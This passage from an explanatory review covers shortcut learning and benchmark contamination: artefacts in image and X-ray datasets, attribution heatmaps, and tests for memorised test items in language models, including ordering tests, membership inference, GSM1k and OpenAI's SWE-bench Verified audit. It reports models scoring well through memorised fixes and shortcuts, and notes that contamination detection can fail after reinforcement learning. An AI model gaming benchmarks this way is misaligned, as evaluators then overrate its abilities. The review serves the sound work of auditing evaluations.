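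The edits can introduce new cues. A network trained on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on images with the object covered, apparently because the size of the covered area gives some information about the class. A plain black background is also unlike any photograph, so *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tests objects on black, on white and on random noise with a roughly natural mix of coarse and fine detail. Xiao and colleagues avoided filling the gaps with a generative model because it might have learned to put an insect in the missing part of a flower.

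Generative filling is less risky for a small object that the auditor already suspects. In ISIC, a public collection of skin images, coloured patches appear only in pictures of benign lesions. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* reports that adding a patch beside a malignant lesion could make a classifier label it benign. Painting the patches out of the training images reduced the effect.

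### Training a classifier to name the dataset

In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of twelve image collections a picture came from, a test they called "Name That Dataset". The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. If the collections had been random samples of the same visual world, no classifier could have done better than guessing on new pictures.

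Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on much larger collections whose makers had aimed for variety. They took a million training images and 10,000 test images from each of YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC and DataComp (both captioned images from the web). A modern network identified the correct collection for 84.7% of the test images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

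Liu and He split one collection at random into three "pseudo-datasets" to check that the procedure itself did not produce these scores. A network could memorise the labels of the training images if there were few enough of them, but it scored about 33% on new images, which is chance level. They also trained a new classifier on each kind of degraded image, in case the original relied on compression or colour processing. These classifiers still scored 78.1% on heavily blurred images and 68.4% on images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, so visible content must be enough for much of the score. The original classifier may still have used compression traces, because these results come from separately trained networks.

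A high score shows that the collections differ, but not how, and the difference may be harmless. People who tried the task noticed more people and scenery in YFCC and more products on white backgrounds in DataComp. To identify the differences, *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) retrains the classifier on transformed images that isolate one type of information at a time.

Signs of an image's source can help predict the answer to a benchmark item when designers merge collections in which the answers are distributed differently, even though the source is not usually the answer itself. Medical datasets often combine sources in this way, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) cites a study that applied the test to 15 public collections of brain scans. The test cannot detect an artefact that links images to labels within a single collection.

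### Mapping and clustering what a model relies on

PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, contained such an artefact. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers that did well on the benchmark. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method based on statistics of small image patches.

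They used an attribution method, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a model's answer. Theirs, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the model's score for a class such as "horse" and distributes it backwards through the model, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the score:

Σ*ₚ* *Rₚ* = *f*(*x*),

where *f*(*x*) is the score for image *x* and *Rₚ* is the share of pixel *p*. Plotting the shares gives a heatmap.

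The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag naming their source. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, but the neural network's prediction barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

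Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, so they also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups similar heatmaps and leaves a person to interpret each group. For the Fisher vector classifier, it produced four groups of horse pictures. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and a source tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures.

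The grouping also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the software padded the edges of the photographs during preprocessing. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's answers. Inspecting the original photographs could not have revealed this shortcut, because they did not contain the padding.

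Attribution maps can be wrong. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check that replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Some popular methods failed this check. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf reported in 2020 that several methods, including versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, produced maps that barely depended on a network's later layers. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that slight changes to an image can also change its map.

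The horse finding holds despite these criticisms, because cutting and pasting the tag confirmed it independently. Heatmaps are more useful for suggesting artefacts than for proving that a model uses them. They are also poorly suited to cues such as overall contrast, which is not located in any particular region.

### Testing for traces that people cannot see

An image can be broken down into patterns of light and dark, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine stripes (high frequencies). Networks can use particular frequencies as shortcuts. To find these shortcuts, an auditor can remove one frequency at a time from the images of a class and measure how much the model's error rises. This takes a long time on a benchmark with many classes and can miss a cue that combines several frequencies.

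Cameras and image software also leave faint traces in the pixels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied these traces in vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. They first tested whether a simple classifier could recover information such as the compression setting from those numbers. If it can, the encoder has kept the trace, although the trace may not affect recognition.

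To measure the effect of compression, the researchers classified each test image by finding the most similar images in a labelled set. Suppose the test image shows a cat. In one run, the labelled cats had the same compression setting as the test image and all other animals had a different one. In the other run, the labelled cats had the different setting. The pictured objects were the same in both runs, so the difference in accuracy shows how much compression interfered with recognition.

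Stojnić and colleagues also planted the artefact themselves. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings, then recompressed a chosen share of its training images with that setting and the rest with random ones. As that share rose, compression interfered more with recognition, and accuracy on the ordinary test images eventually fell. But accuracy rose on test images recompressed in the same way as the training images. A standard test split, drawn from the same recompressed collection, would therefore have favoured the networks that relied most on compression.

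Ordinary ImageNet also contains this artefact, but only weakly. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1, the association between compression and class is 0.047 in the standard version and 0.067 in a larger one. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression, but the two versions also differ in size and classes, so the planted artefact is better evidence that the association causes the sensitivity.

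Camera settings also vary with the subject. In a large collection of web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. When Stojnić and colleagues selected training images to strengthen such associations, encoders trained on those images became more sensitive to the type of camera.

Training on the planted compression artefact also increased sensitivity to resizing and camera make, so testing for one processing trace may reveal reliance on others. Colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion during training reduced this sensitivity and raised accuracy on a set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, though the accuracy gain may have had other causes.

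### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their dataset contained 158,323 scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. Separate networks correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. Geirhos and colleagues mention one cue, a metal token on scans from a particular hospital.

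Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans, so knowing a scan's source helped greatly in predicting pneumonia. Medical studies often report AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive scan a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without examining any lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

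A network trained on scans from both sources scored 0.931 on new scans from those sources and 0.815 on the Indiana scans. The Indiana score is imprecise because only about 1% of those 3,807 scans showed pneumonia. It is still well above the chance level of 0.5, even though all the Indiana scans came from one institution, so the network could not use a scan's source to predict pneumonia. The network had therefore learned something about pneumonia, but much less than one would infer from 0.931. When Zech and colleagues sampled the data to widen the difference in pneumonia rates between the two sources, performance improved on the pooled test but not at Indiana.

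Early datasets for detecting COVID-19 were a more extreme case, because the positive and negative scans often came from separate collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, assembled two such datasets, trained networks on each and tested them on both. AUC was about 0.99 on held-back scans from the same dataset and between 0.7 and 0.8 on the other. They concluded that shortcuts accounted for most of the networks' performance. Attribution maps often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side and the edges of the scan.

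Testing at an outside hospital can also miss a shortcut. If both hospitals use the same style of marker for their sickest patients, a network that relies on the marker will do well at both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn against relying on external tests alone. They found that shortcuts can arise even when data collection is closer to ideal.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more targeted test that uses a separate detector for each suspected artefact. If a detector for image sharpness can tell COVID-19 scans from negative ones, sharpness predicts the diagnosis in that dataset. The detectors found sharpness and contrast artefacts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists. They found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals, but those datasets could still contain artefacts for which there was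 no detector.

The problem extends beyond X-rays. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* examined 13 datasets that included CT scans, heart recordings and lung sounds. Performance estimates were often too high, by up to 20% on average, because models had learned patterns in how the data were collected.

### Why inspecting the images did not reveal the cues

Some of these cues, such as slight differences in compression, are too faint to see. A radiologist can see others, such as a side marker or a metal token, but has no reason to study them when looking for disease. Each scan also looks normal on its own, and the artefact appears only when someone compares the markers on hundreds of positive scans with those on hundreds of negative ones. Similarly, a source tag on one horse picture looks harmless until someone notices how rarely the other classes have one.

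Expertise may help little even when people are looking for differences between datasets. Liu and He asked 20 machine-learning researchers to each name the source of 100 images, with no time limit and with labelled training images to browse. Their average accuracy was 45.4%, compared with the network's 84.7%. The 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest. Participants noticed some real patterns, such as white backgrounds in DataComp, but many of their other clues occurred in all three collections.

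### Can a set of models find every shortcut?

In 2025, Wenhao Zhou and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed shortcut hull learning, a method they say can diagnose all the shortcuts in a dataset. The "hull" is the smallest set of features that captures those shortcuts. To find it, they train several models of different designs on the same data and combine what the models learn. A convolutional network tends to favour local patterns, while a transformer can compare distant parts of an image directly, so one may find a shortcut that the other misses.

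They used the method to build a dataset about topology, the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as its number of holes. They describe the dataset as free of shortcuts. Convolutional networks outperformed transformers on it, contrary to the common view that convolutional networks are worse at recognising the overall structure of an image.

The claim of completeness holds only if at least one model in the set learns each shortcut, and two papers give reason to doubt that this happens. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that networks rely on some cues more than others even when all of them predict the label equally well. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used images that each joined a digit to a photograph, much like those of Shah and colleagues, and a standard network again relied only on the digit. A set of such networks would have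 missed the photographs.

Changing the network's activation function, the simple operation each unit applies to its input, made the network rely more on the photograph. Using a variety of models therefore helps, but nobody can know in advance which differences will matter. An auditor could remove each cue the models use and train them again. Even if the retrained models use no further shortcuts, a different model might.

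Using more detection methods does not guarantee finding every artefact either. *ShortKit-ML*, a software toolkit with more than 20 detection methods, gave more stable evidence when it combined several of them, but the methods sometimes disagreed.

Another approach is to rule out shortcuts when generating the data. In *TopoPerception*, Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) generate synthetic images in three topological classes and ask the same multiple-choice question about each one. Because the wording never changes, a model cannot infer the answer from the text. They argue that it cannot infer the answer from local details either, because topology depends on the whole image. On the easiest level, seven leading models of 2025 scored between 12.0% and 33.3%. The question has five options, but only three are ever correct, so always choosing the same one of those three would score 33.3%.

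These scores suggest that the models had no shortcut available without training on the task, but a model trained on similar images might still find one. The argument from topology rules out only local shortcuts, and the total number of dark pixels is an easily counted property of the whole image. If it differed between the three classes, a trained model could use it without recognising how the shapes connect. Designers can check for this by training a classifier on the pixel count alone.

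## Telling memorisation from ability

A model can memorise a benchmark that contains no artefacts. Suppose a designer draws 1,000 pairs of four-digit numbers at random and asks for their products. A probe trained on some of the questions with one number hidden would almost never get the rest right. But a model that was trained on the questions and answers could score 100% without being able to multiply.

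Memorised answers don help a model with new questions, whereas a shortcut that relies on an artefact still works on new items made in the same way, because they contain the same artefact. Fresh test sets are therefore the strongest check for memorisation, but they take a lot of work to make. Auditors often start with easier tests, chosen according to whether they have the training data, the probabilities that the model assigns to text, or only its answers.

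### Searching the training data

An auditor who has the training data can search it for the test items. For text, the usual method is to count the runs of *n* consecutive words, called n-grams, that an item shares with training documents. Short runs cause false alarms. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) examined documents held out of the Pile, a public collection of training text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training documents, as did 76.9% of those in held-out GitHub code. Longer runs cause fewer false alarms but are more likely to miss a reworded item.

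Finding copies does not show how much they raised the score. In the fake-news collection that Verma audited, 19.4% of the articles in a random test split appeared word for word in the training split. Yet the classifier's F1 barely fell when Verma removed the copies along with two other giveaways.

Copies of images are harder to find, since a crop or a change of colour can alter every pixel. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched for copies in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs, each with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained a network on each collection and used it to turn every image into a list of numbers, so that similar images had similar lists. For each test image, they found the training image with the most similar list. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 in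 a row were clearly different.

The CIFAR-10 training set contained duplicates of 286 test images, and the CIFAR-100 training set contained duplicates of 891. Including duplicates within the test sets, about 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had a duplicate. Most pairs were the same photograph processed differently. ResNet-110, a standard network, misclassified 26.1% of the whole CIFAR-100 test set, but 2.9% of the test images that had a duplicate in training.

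Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source. The average error of six networks rose by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100, and the networks' ranking barely changed. Memorisation may not explain all of that rise, because the replacements were probably somewhat harder. Going by the published figures, ResNet-110 misclassified more than a third of the replacement images in CIFAR-100, but only about 28% of the original images without a duplicate in the training set.

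The number of duplicates also depends on how a duplicate is defined. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from a set of 80 million tiny images. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) removed 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 duplicates of CIFAR-100 test images from that set. Under a looser definition from earlier work, the set contains nearly 14 million duplicates of 10,000 test images.

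Some duplicates between training and test data have little effect on scores. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) describes networks pre-trained on very large image collections and adapted to smaller benchmarks. Removing near-duplicates of the pre-training images from the test sets barely changed the results. One likely reason is that the networks had seen the pictures during pre-training but not the benchmarks' labels for them.

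### Testing whether a model prefers the published order

Few developers publish their training data, but an auditor who can obtain the probability that a language model assigns to a text can also test for contamination using the order of items in a benchmark file. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) describe this test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. The order of items is usually arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should not, on average, assign the published order a higher probability than any other. Training on the file makes its text more probable, including the sequence of items, so a contaminated model may assign the published order a higher probability than other orders.

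The auditor joins the items into one long text in the published order and records its probability. The auditor then shuffles the items *m* times and records the probability of each shuffled version. If *k* of these versions are more probable than the published one, the p-value is

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

If the published order is more probable than each of 99 shuffles, *p* is 0.01. An uncontaminated model would produce a result this extreme about once in 100 tests. If three of the shuffles are more probable than the published order, *p* is 0.04. With 99 shuffles, *p* cannot fall below 0.01, however much more probable the published order is. A p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles of the whole file.

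To avoid this, Oren and colleagues divide the file into blocks of consecutive items and shuffle only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published version. For a clean model, these differences should average zero, and a t-test can check whether they do. Suppose a file has 50 blocks, and the differences have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5. The *t* statistic is 2 / (5/√50) ≈ 2.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.003.

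They tried the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on text with ten test sets planted in it. It detected all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times, with p-values of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less in the block version, but missed all three that appeared once. In further runs, detection began at around four copies. They then tested four open models on eight public benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the ARC science questions, which is borderline after allowing for about thirty tests.

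The method can also miss a benchmark if the training data contains it in a different order or wording. It gives false alarms when the published order is not random. It flagged GPT-2 or BioMedLM on 14 of the 57 files in the exam benchmark MMLU. Neither model could have trained on those files, because GPT-2 is older than MMLU and BioMedLM was trained only on biomedical text.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports that the test flagged several multilingual benchmarks in three 7-billion-parameter models, including XQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text. If a file keeps questions about the same passage together, even a model that wasn't trained on the file will probably assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues advise designers to shuffle their items before publication and to say that they did.

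### Testing whether a model has seen a particular text

A membership test is used to judge whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest version flags any text the model gives a high enough probability. Common phrases get a high probability whether or not the text was in the training data, so other versions compare the probability with a second model's, or use only the text's least probable words.

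Duan and colleagues ran five membership tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC for telling training texts from unseen ones stayed below 0.6, little better than guessing, except on computer code. Large models are usually trained on each document about once, among a vast number of others, which leaves little trace. The tests also tended to classify a training text as unseen after the researchers changed a few of its words.

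Earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they compared text from before a model's training cut-off with text from after it. Newer text mentions newer events, so a test can separate the two groups without detecting membership. This difference in dates was an artefact of the evaluation, and the membership tests had relied on it as a shortcut.

Stronger tests of whether a model was trained on a given text help only a little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained 128 reference models on random halves of a text collection. For each text, they compared the target model's behaviour with that of reference models that had and had not been trained on it. AUC stayed below 0.7 for models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained once on their data. When a 44-million-parameter model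 was instead trained twice on half the data, AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Training 128 reference copies of a leading model would be too expensive for any auditor.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership tests work on language models, but only when they pool evidence from several documents. Benchmarks suit this approach because they contain many items. If a test has an AUC of 0.55 on single items, and the scores are independent and normally distributed, averaging over 100 items raises the AUC to about 0.90. Pooling also amplifies any other difference between the suspected items and the unseen ones used for comparison, such as their dates, so the auditor needs the two sets to match in everything else.

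These tests are least reliable on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) evaluates ten detection methods and finds that fine-tuning a base model on test items left traces, but later reinforcement learning on clean items could hide them. Training an advanced reasoning model on test items with worked solutions left hardly any evidence. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing methods fail when contamination happens during reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of making particular texts more probable. A negative result on a current reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that it has not seen the benchmark.

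*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses another signal, the change in a model's confidence about an item after it has seen other items from the same benchmark. Such examples usually help with unfamiliar material, so a fall in confidence suggests that the model had already memorised the item. In four open models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, confidence fell on 21% to 78% of items in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with less than 10% of items in two comparison sets.

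As a control, the paper uses a version of GSM8K that keeps the questions but redefines the arithmetic operators. The score on this version was zero, which the paper attributes to the absence of memorised text. However, examples are especially useful when the operators are unfamiliar, so confidence would probably have risen on these items even if the text had been memorised.

### When only the answers are available

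If a model returns only text, as many commercial models do, an auditor can give it a fragment of a test item and check whether it produces the rest. Oren and colleagues describe one such test from 2023, in which GPT-4 judges how close the completion is to the original. An exact match is convincing evidence of memorisation if the item contains arbitrary details, such as an odd name or price. But a model can guess the rest of a formulaic item, and a model that remembers only the answer will fail to reproduce the question.

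The auditor can also compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cut-off. If the model does much better on the earlier problems, it may have memorised them. As with the membership tests, the two groups may differ in other ways; for example, the later problems may be harder. An older model whose cut-off precedes both groups can serve as a control. If it shows the same drop, memorisation is not the cause.

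*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) introduces ArxivRollBench, which takes its questions from recent research preprints and replaces them with each new edition. A score on new questions can still be unreliable if there are too few of them. In the first 2026 edition, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 66.7% on one type of physics question, with an error of 27.2 points. Two right answers out of three would give those figures, so the score may rest on only three answers.

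### ImageNetV2: lower scores, same ranking

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade. Even without training on those images, researchers could have fitted their models to the test set by keeping the settings that scored best. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a new test set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2, to check whether this had happened. They took candidates from Flickr, the original source, and asked crowd workers to pick the ones that showed a given class. They then chose images whose *selection frequency*, the share of workers who picked an image, matched that of the original test images.

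Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A straight line fits the scores, in per cent:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

By this formula, a model that scores 60% on the original images should score 46.4% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% should score 68.6%, so a 20-point lead grows to about 22 points. If the better models had gained their lead by fitting the original images, the lead should have shrunk.

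Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting to the old test set was an unlikely explanation. To support this, they made two more test sets from the same candidate images, using ones that more of the workers had picked.

| Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|
| 0.73 (ImageNetV2) | −11.8 points |
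| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, and a small change in how they chose the images was enough to remove the drop. They could not rule out that overfitting had lowered every model's score by about the same number of points.

Later work has explained more of the drop. With about ten workers per image, some images reach a high selection frequency by luck, so matching on that frequency lets in images that are harder than they appear. Correcting for this kind of bias cut the unexplained drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, according to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of the drop to images with more than one valid label, where a reasonable answer can count as wrong.

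Some of the labels are wrong despite the manual check. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) picks out ImageNetV2 images that models tend to fail on. 36 other models were right 23% of the time on these images, and 45% of the time on those whose labels passed verification. An auditor who selects the hardest items therefore also selects many mislabelled ones.

ImageNetV2 copies the original labelling procedure, so it cannot show whether models have learned the quirks of that procedure. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the original ImageNet images with a more careful method. With the new labels, the gains of recent models were substantially smaller than reported.

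### New maths problems and the problem of matching difficulty

Language models are trained on much of the public web, where benchmark files are easy to find. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI made GSM1k, a fresh counterpart to GSM8K (Zhang, Da and colleagues, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the intended one.

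Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test items (the squared rank correlation was 0.36), as would be expected if they had partly memorised them. Even models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it.

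A gap would also appear if GSM1k were harder, so Zhang and colleagues tested people on both sets. Fourteen annotators who had not written any of the problems solved as many as they could in 15 minutes, with pay that depended on the number solved. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems appeared no harder. But with so few people and standard deviations of about one problem, the test could have missed that GSM1k was modestly harder, perhaps by half a problem.

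Human solvers are useful here because they are unlikely to have memorised either set. Old models can be used in the same way. Zhang and colleagues chose GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B because neither model had been exposed to GSM8K, and each model scored about the same on both sets. These models are weak at maths, though, so their scores had little room to differ.

The comparison between models is more persuasive. If GSM1k were simply harder, we would expect most strong models to score lower on it, but several Claude models scored slightly higher. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the gaps could still come from a kind of difficulty that was not matched between the two sets, or from overfitting to the surface conventions of GSM8K. It proposes training a classifier to tell the sets apart by superficial features, much as Liu and He trained a network to identify the source of an image. If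 the classifier does no better than chance, the matching worked. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check with people, who correctly picked the one GSM1k problem out of five 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Mistral-7B shows how much the choice of test matters. The ordering test found no sign of contamination on GSM8K (p = 0.507), yet the Mistral family did consistently worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. These results are compatible because the ordering test can miss reworded copies and single copies, and a model can overfit to the style of GSM8K without having seen any test items.

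GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, takes less work to build. It turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. Models often score lower on these versions than on the originals, which *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) takes as a sign of memorisation. But *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) notes that the new numbers come from outside the GSM8K distribution and could make the arithmetic harder. Zhang and colleagues had removed some candidate problems from GSM1k because language models struggle with larger numbers.

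Rewording a problem while keeping its numbers avoids that difficulty but is a weaker check. A model can no longer match the text word for word, but it may still reproduce a memorised answer from the numbers. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) rewords all 1,319 GSM8K test questions this way.

Regenerated items can also show that a finding is not due to memorisation. *The Readout Shortcut* examines the effect of shuffling the steps of a worked solution before a small model gives its final answer. On GSM8K, a Qwen model kept 68% of its performance and a Llama model kept 83%. On the regenerated problems in GSM-Symbolic, the figures were 73% and 81%, so recall of the original problems cannot explain why the order of the steps matters so little.

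The 2026 studies above mostly use models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. GSM8K is little help in comparing the leading models, because the best ones already scored above 95% on it in 2024. A coding benchmark provides more recent evidence about those models.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks, each based on a reported problem in one of 12 public Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before a human programmer fixed it, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it that February.

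To look for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description and human-written fix. GPT-5 then tried different prompts across 15 turns to get another model to reproduce them. In the strongest cases, a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Given part of a description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a description and its fix from little more than the task's ID.

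Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code and the comment above them word for word. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because those lines were in the public code until the human fix deleted them, and any model attempting the task could read them there. OpenAI reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. It does not say how many tasks these were or how much this affected the models' scores.

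OpenAI also examined the tests. It selected 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions, for example because a function did not have a name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for features that the task had not requested. A further 5.1% had other faults. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model often failed.

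The two problems make each other worse. When a test checks for a detail that the task description leaves out, a model that solves the task properly can fail, while a model that remembers the human fix can supply the detail and pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the parameter had probably appeared around version 4.1 of the project.

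The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that solved the other 418 tasks but none of these would score 83.6%. A second model that solved only 400 of the sound tasks but passed 31 of the faulty ones from memory would score 86.2% and rank higher, despite being worse at programming. The best reported score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, close enough to 83.6% for prior exposure to the tasks to matter when comparing leading models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

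### What private test sets can and cannot fix

A model cannot pick up test items from the web if designers write new ones and never publish them. Keeping the benchmark file secret is not enough when the material is already public. The fixes in SWE-bench Verified were online before anyone turned them into a benchmark, which is why OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately.

Testing a commercial model still means sending the items to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues believed that developers do not usually train on such data, but they kept back a few GSM1k problems in case this was wrong. They also promised to publish the full set by June 2025. Later models may train on the published set, so a private test set has to be replaced from time to time. Each replacement needs a check that its items are no harder than the old ones.

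Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty items. Three experts had independently reviewed each task before it entered SWE-bench Verified, but the later audit still found dozens of serious faults. When a test set is private, other researchers must rely on its designers to audit it and report the results honestly.

Repeated scoring can inflate results even if nobody sees the items. If a developer submitted 100 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, to a private test of 1,000 items, the best would score about 83% by luck. Recht and colleagues found little sign of this kind of selection on ImageNet, but limiting the number of submissions is a simple precaution.

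Private items can contain the same artefacts as public ones. If a private test set were built from VSI-Bench's templates, for example, models could probably exploit the same patterns that Brown and colleagues found in the public one. Detecting such a shortcut requires items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

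## Counterexamples that separate the shortcut from the ability

A counterexample item is a test item on which a suspected shortcut and the intended ability give different answers. To write one, a researcher must first state the shortcut precisely enough to work out its answer to any item. "The model relies on superficial cues" is too vague for this, but "the model answers 'cow' whenever there is grass and never otherwise" is precise enough, and a photograph of a cow on sand is a counterexample to it. The researcher then finds or writes items that the shortcut gets wrong, and works out the scores that the shortcut and the intended ability would each get on them.

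Suppose each item has two options. A model with the intended ability should score about as well as people do, a model that guesses should score about 50%, and a model that follows the shortcut should score close to zero. A score far below 50% is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than one near 50%. Blurry pictures or strange wording can reduce a model to guessing, but they would rarely make it choose the wrong option nine times out of ten.

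### Cue words in an argument test

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model picks which of two assumptions, called warrants, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is "Other search engines do not redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google". Choosing between them by reasoning requires some knowledge of search engines and monopolies.

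In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT, a leading language model of the time, on the task's 1,210 training items. The best of 20 runs scored 77%, and the median run scored 71.2%. Untrained people averaged 79.8% and trained people 90.9%. Niven and Kao were surprised that BERT scored so close to people when it lacked the necessary knowledge, so they examined the items it answered correctly most often. BERT appeared to be using particular words in the warrants, especially "not".

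They defined three quantities to measure how useful such a cue is. Its *applicability* α is the number of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains the cue. Its *productivity* π is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is correct. Its *coverage* ξ is α divided by the total number of items, *n*.

For example, suppose a test has 10 items. "Not" appears in just one of the warrants in 6 of them, and that warrant is the right one in 4 of the 6. Then α = 6, π = 4/6 ≈ 0.67 and ξ = 6/10 = 0.6. A model that picks the warrant with "not" where it can, and guesses on the other items, has an expected accuracy of

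ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 60%.

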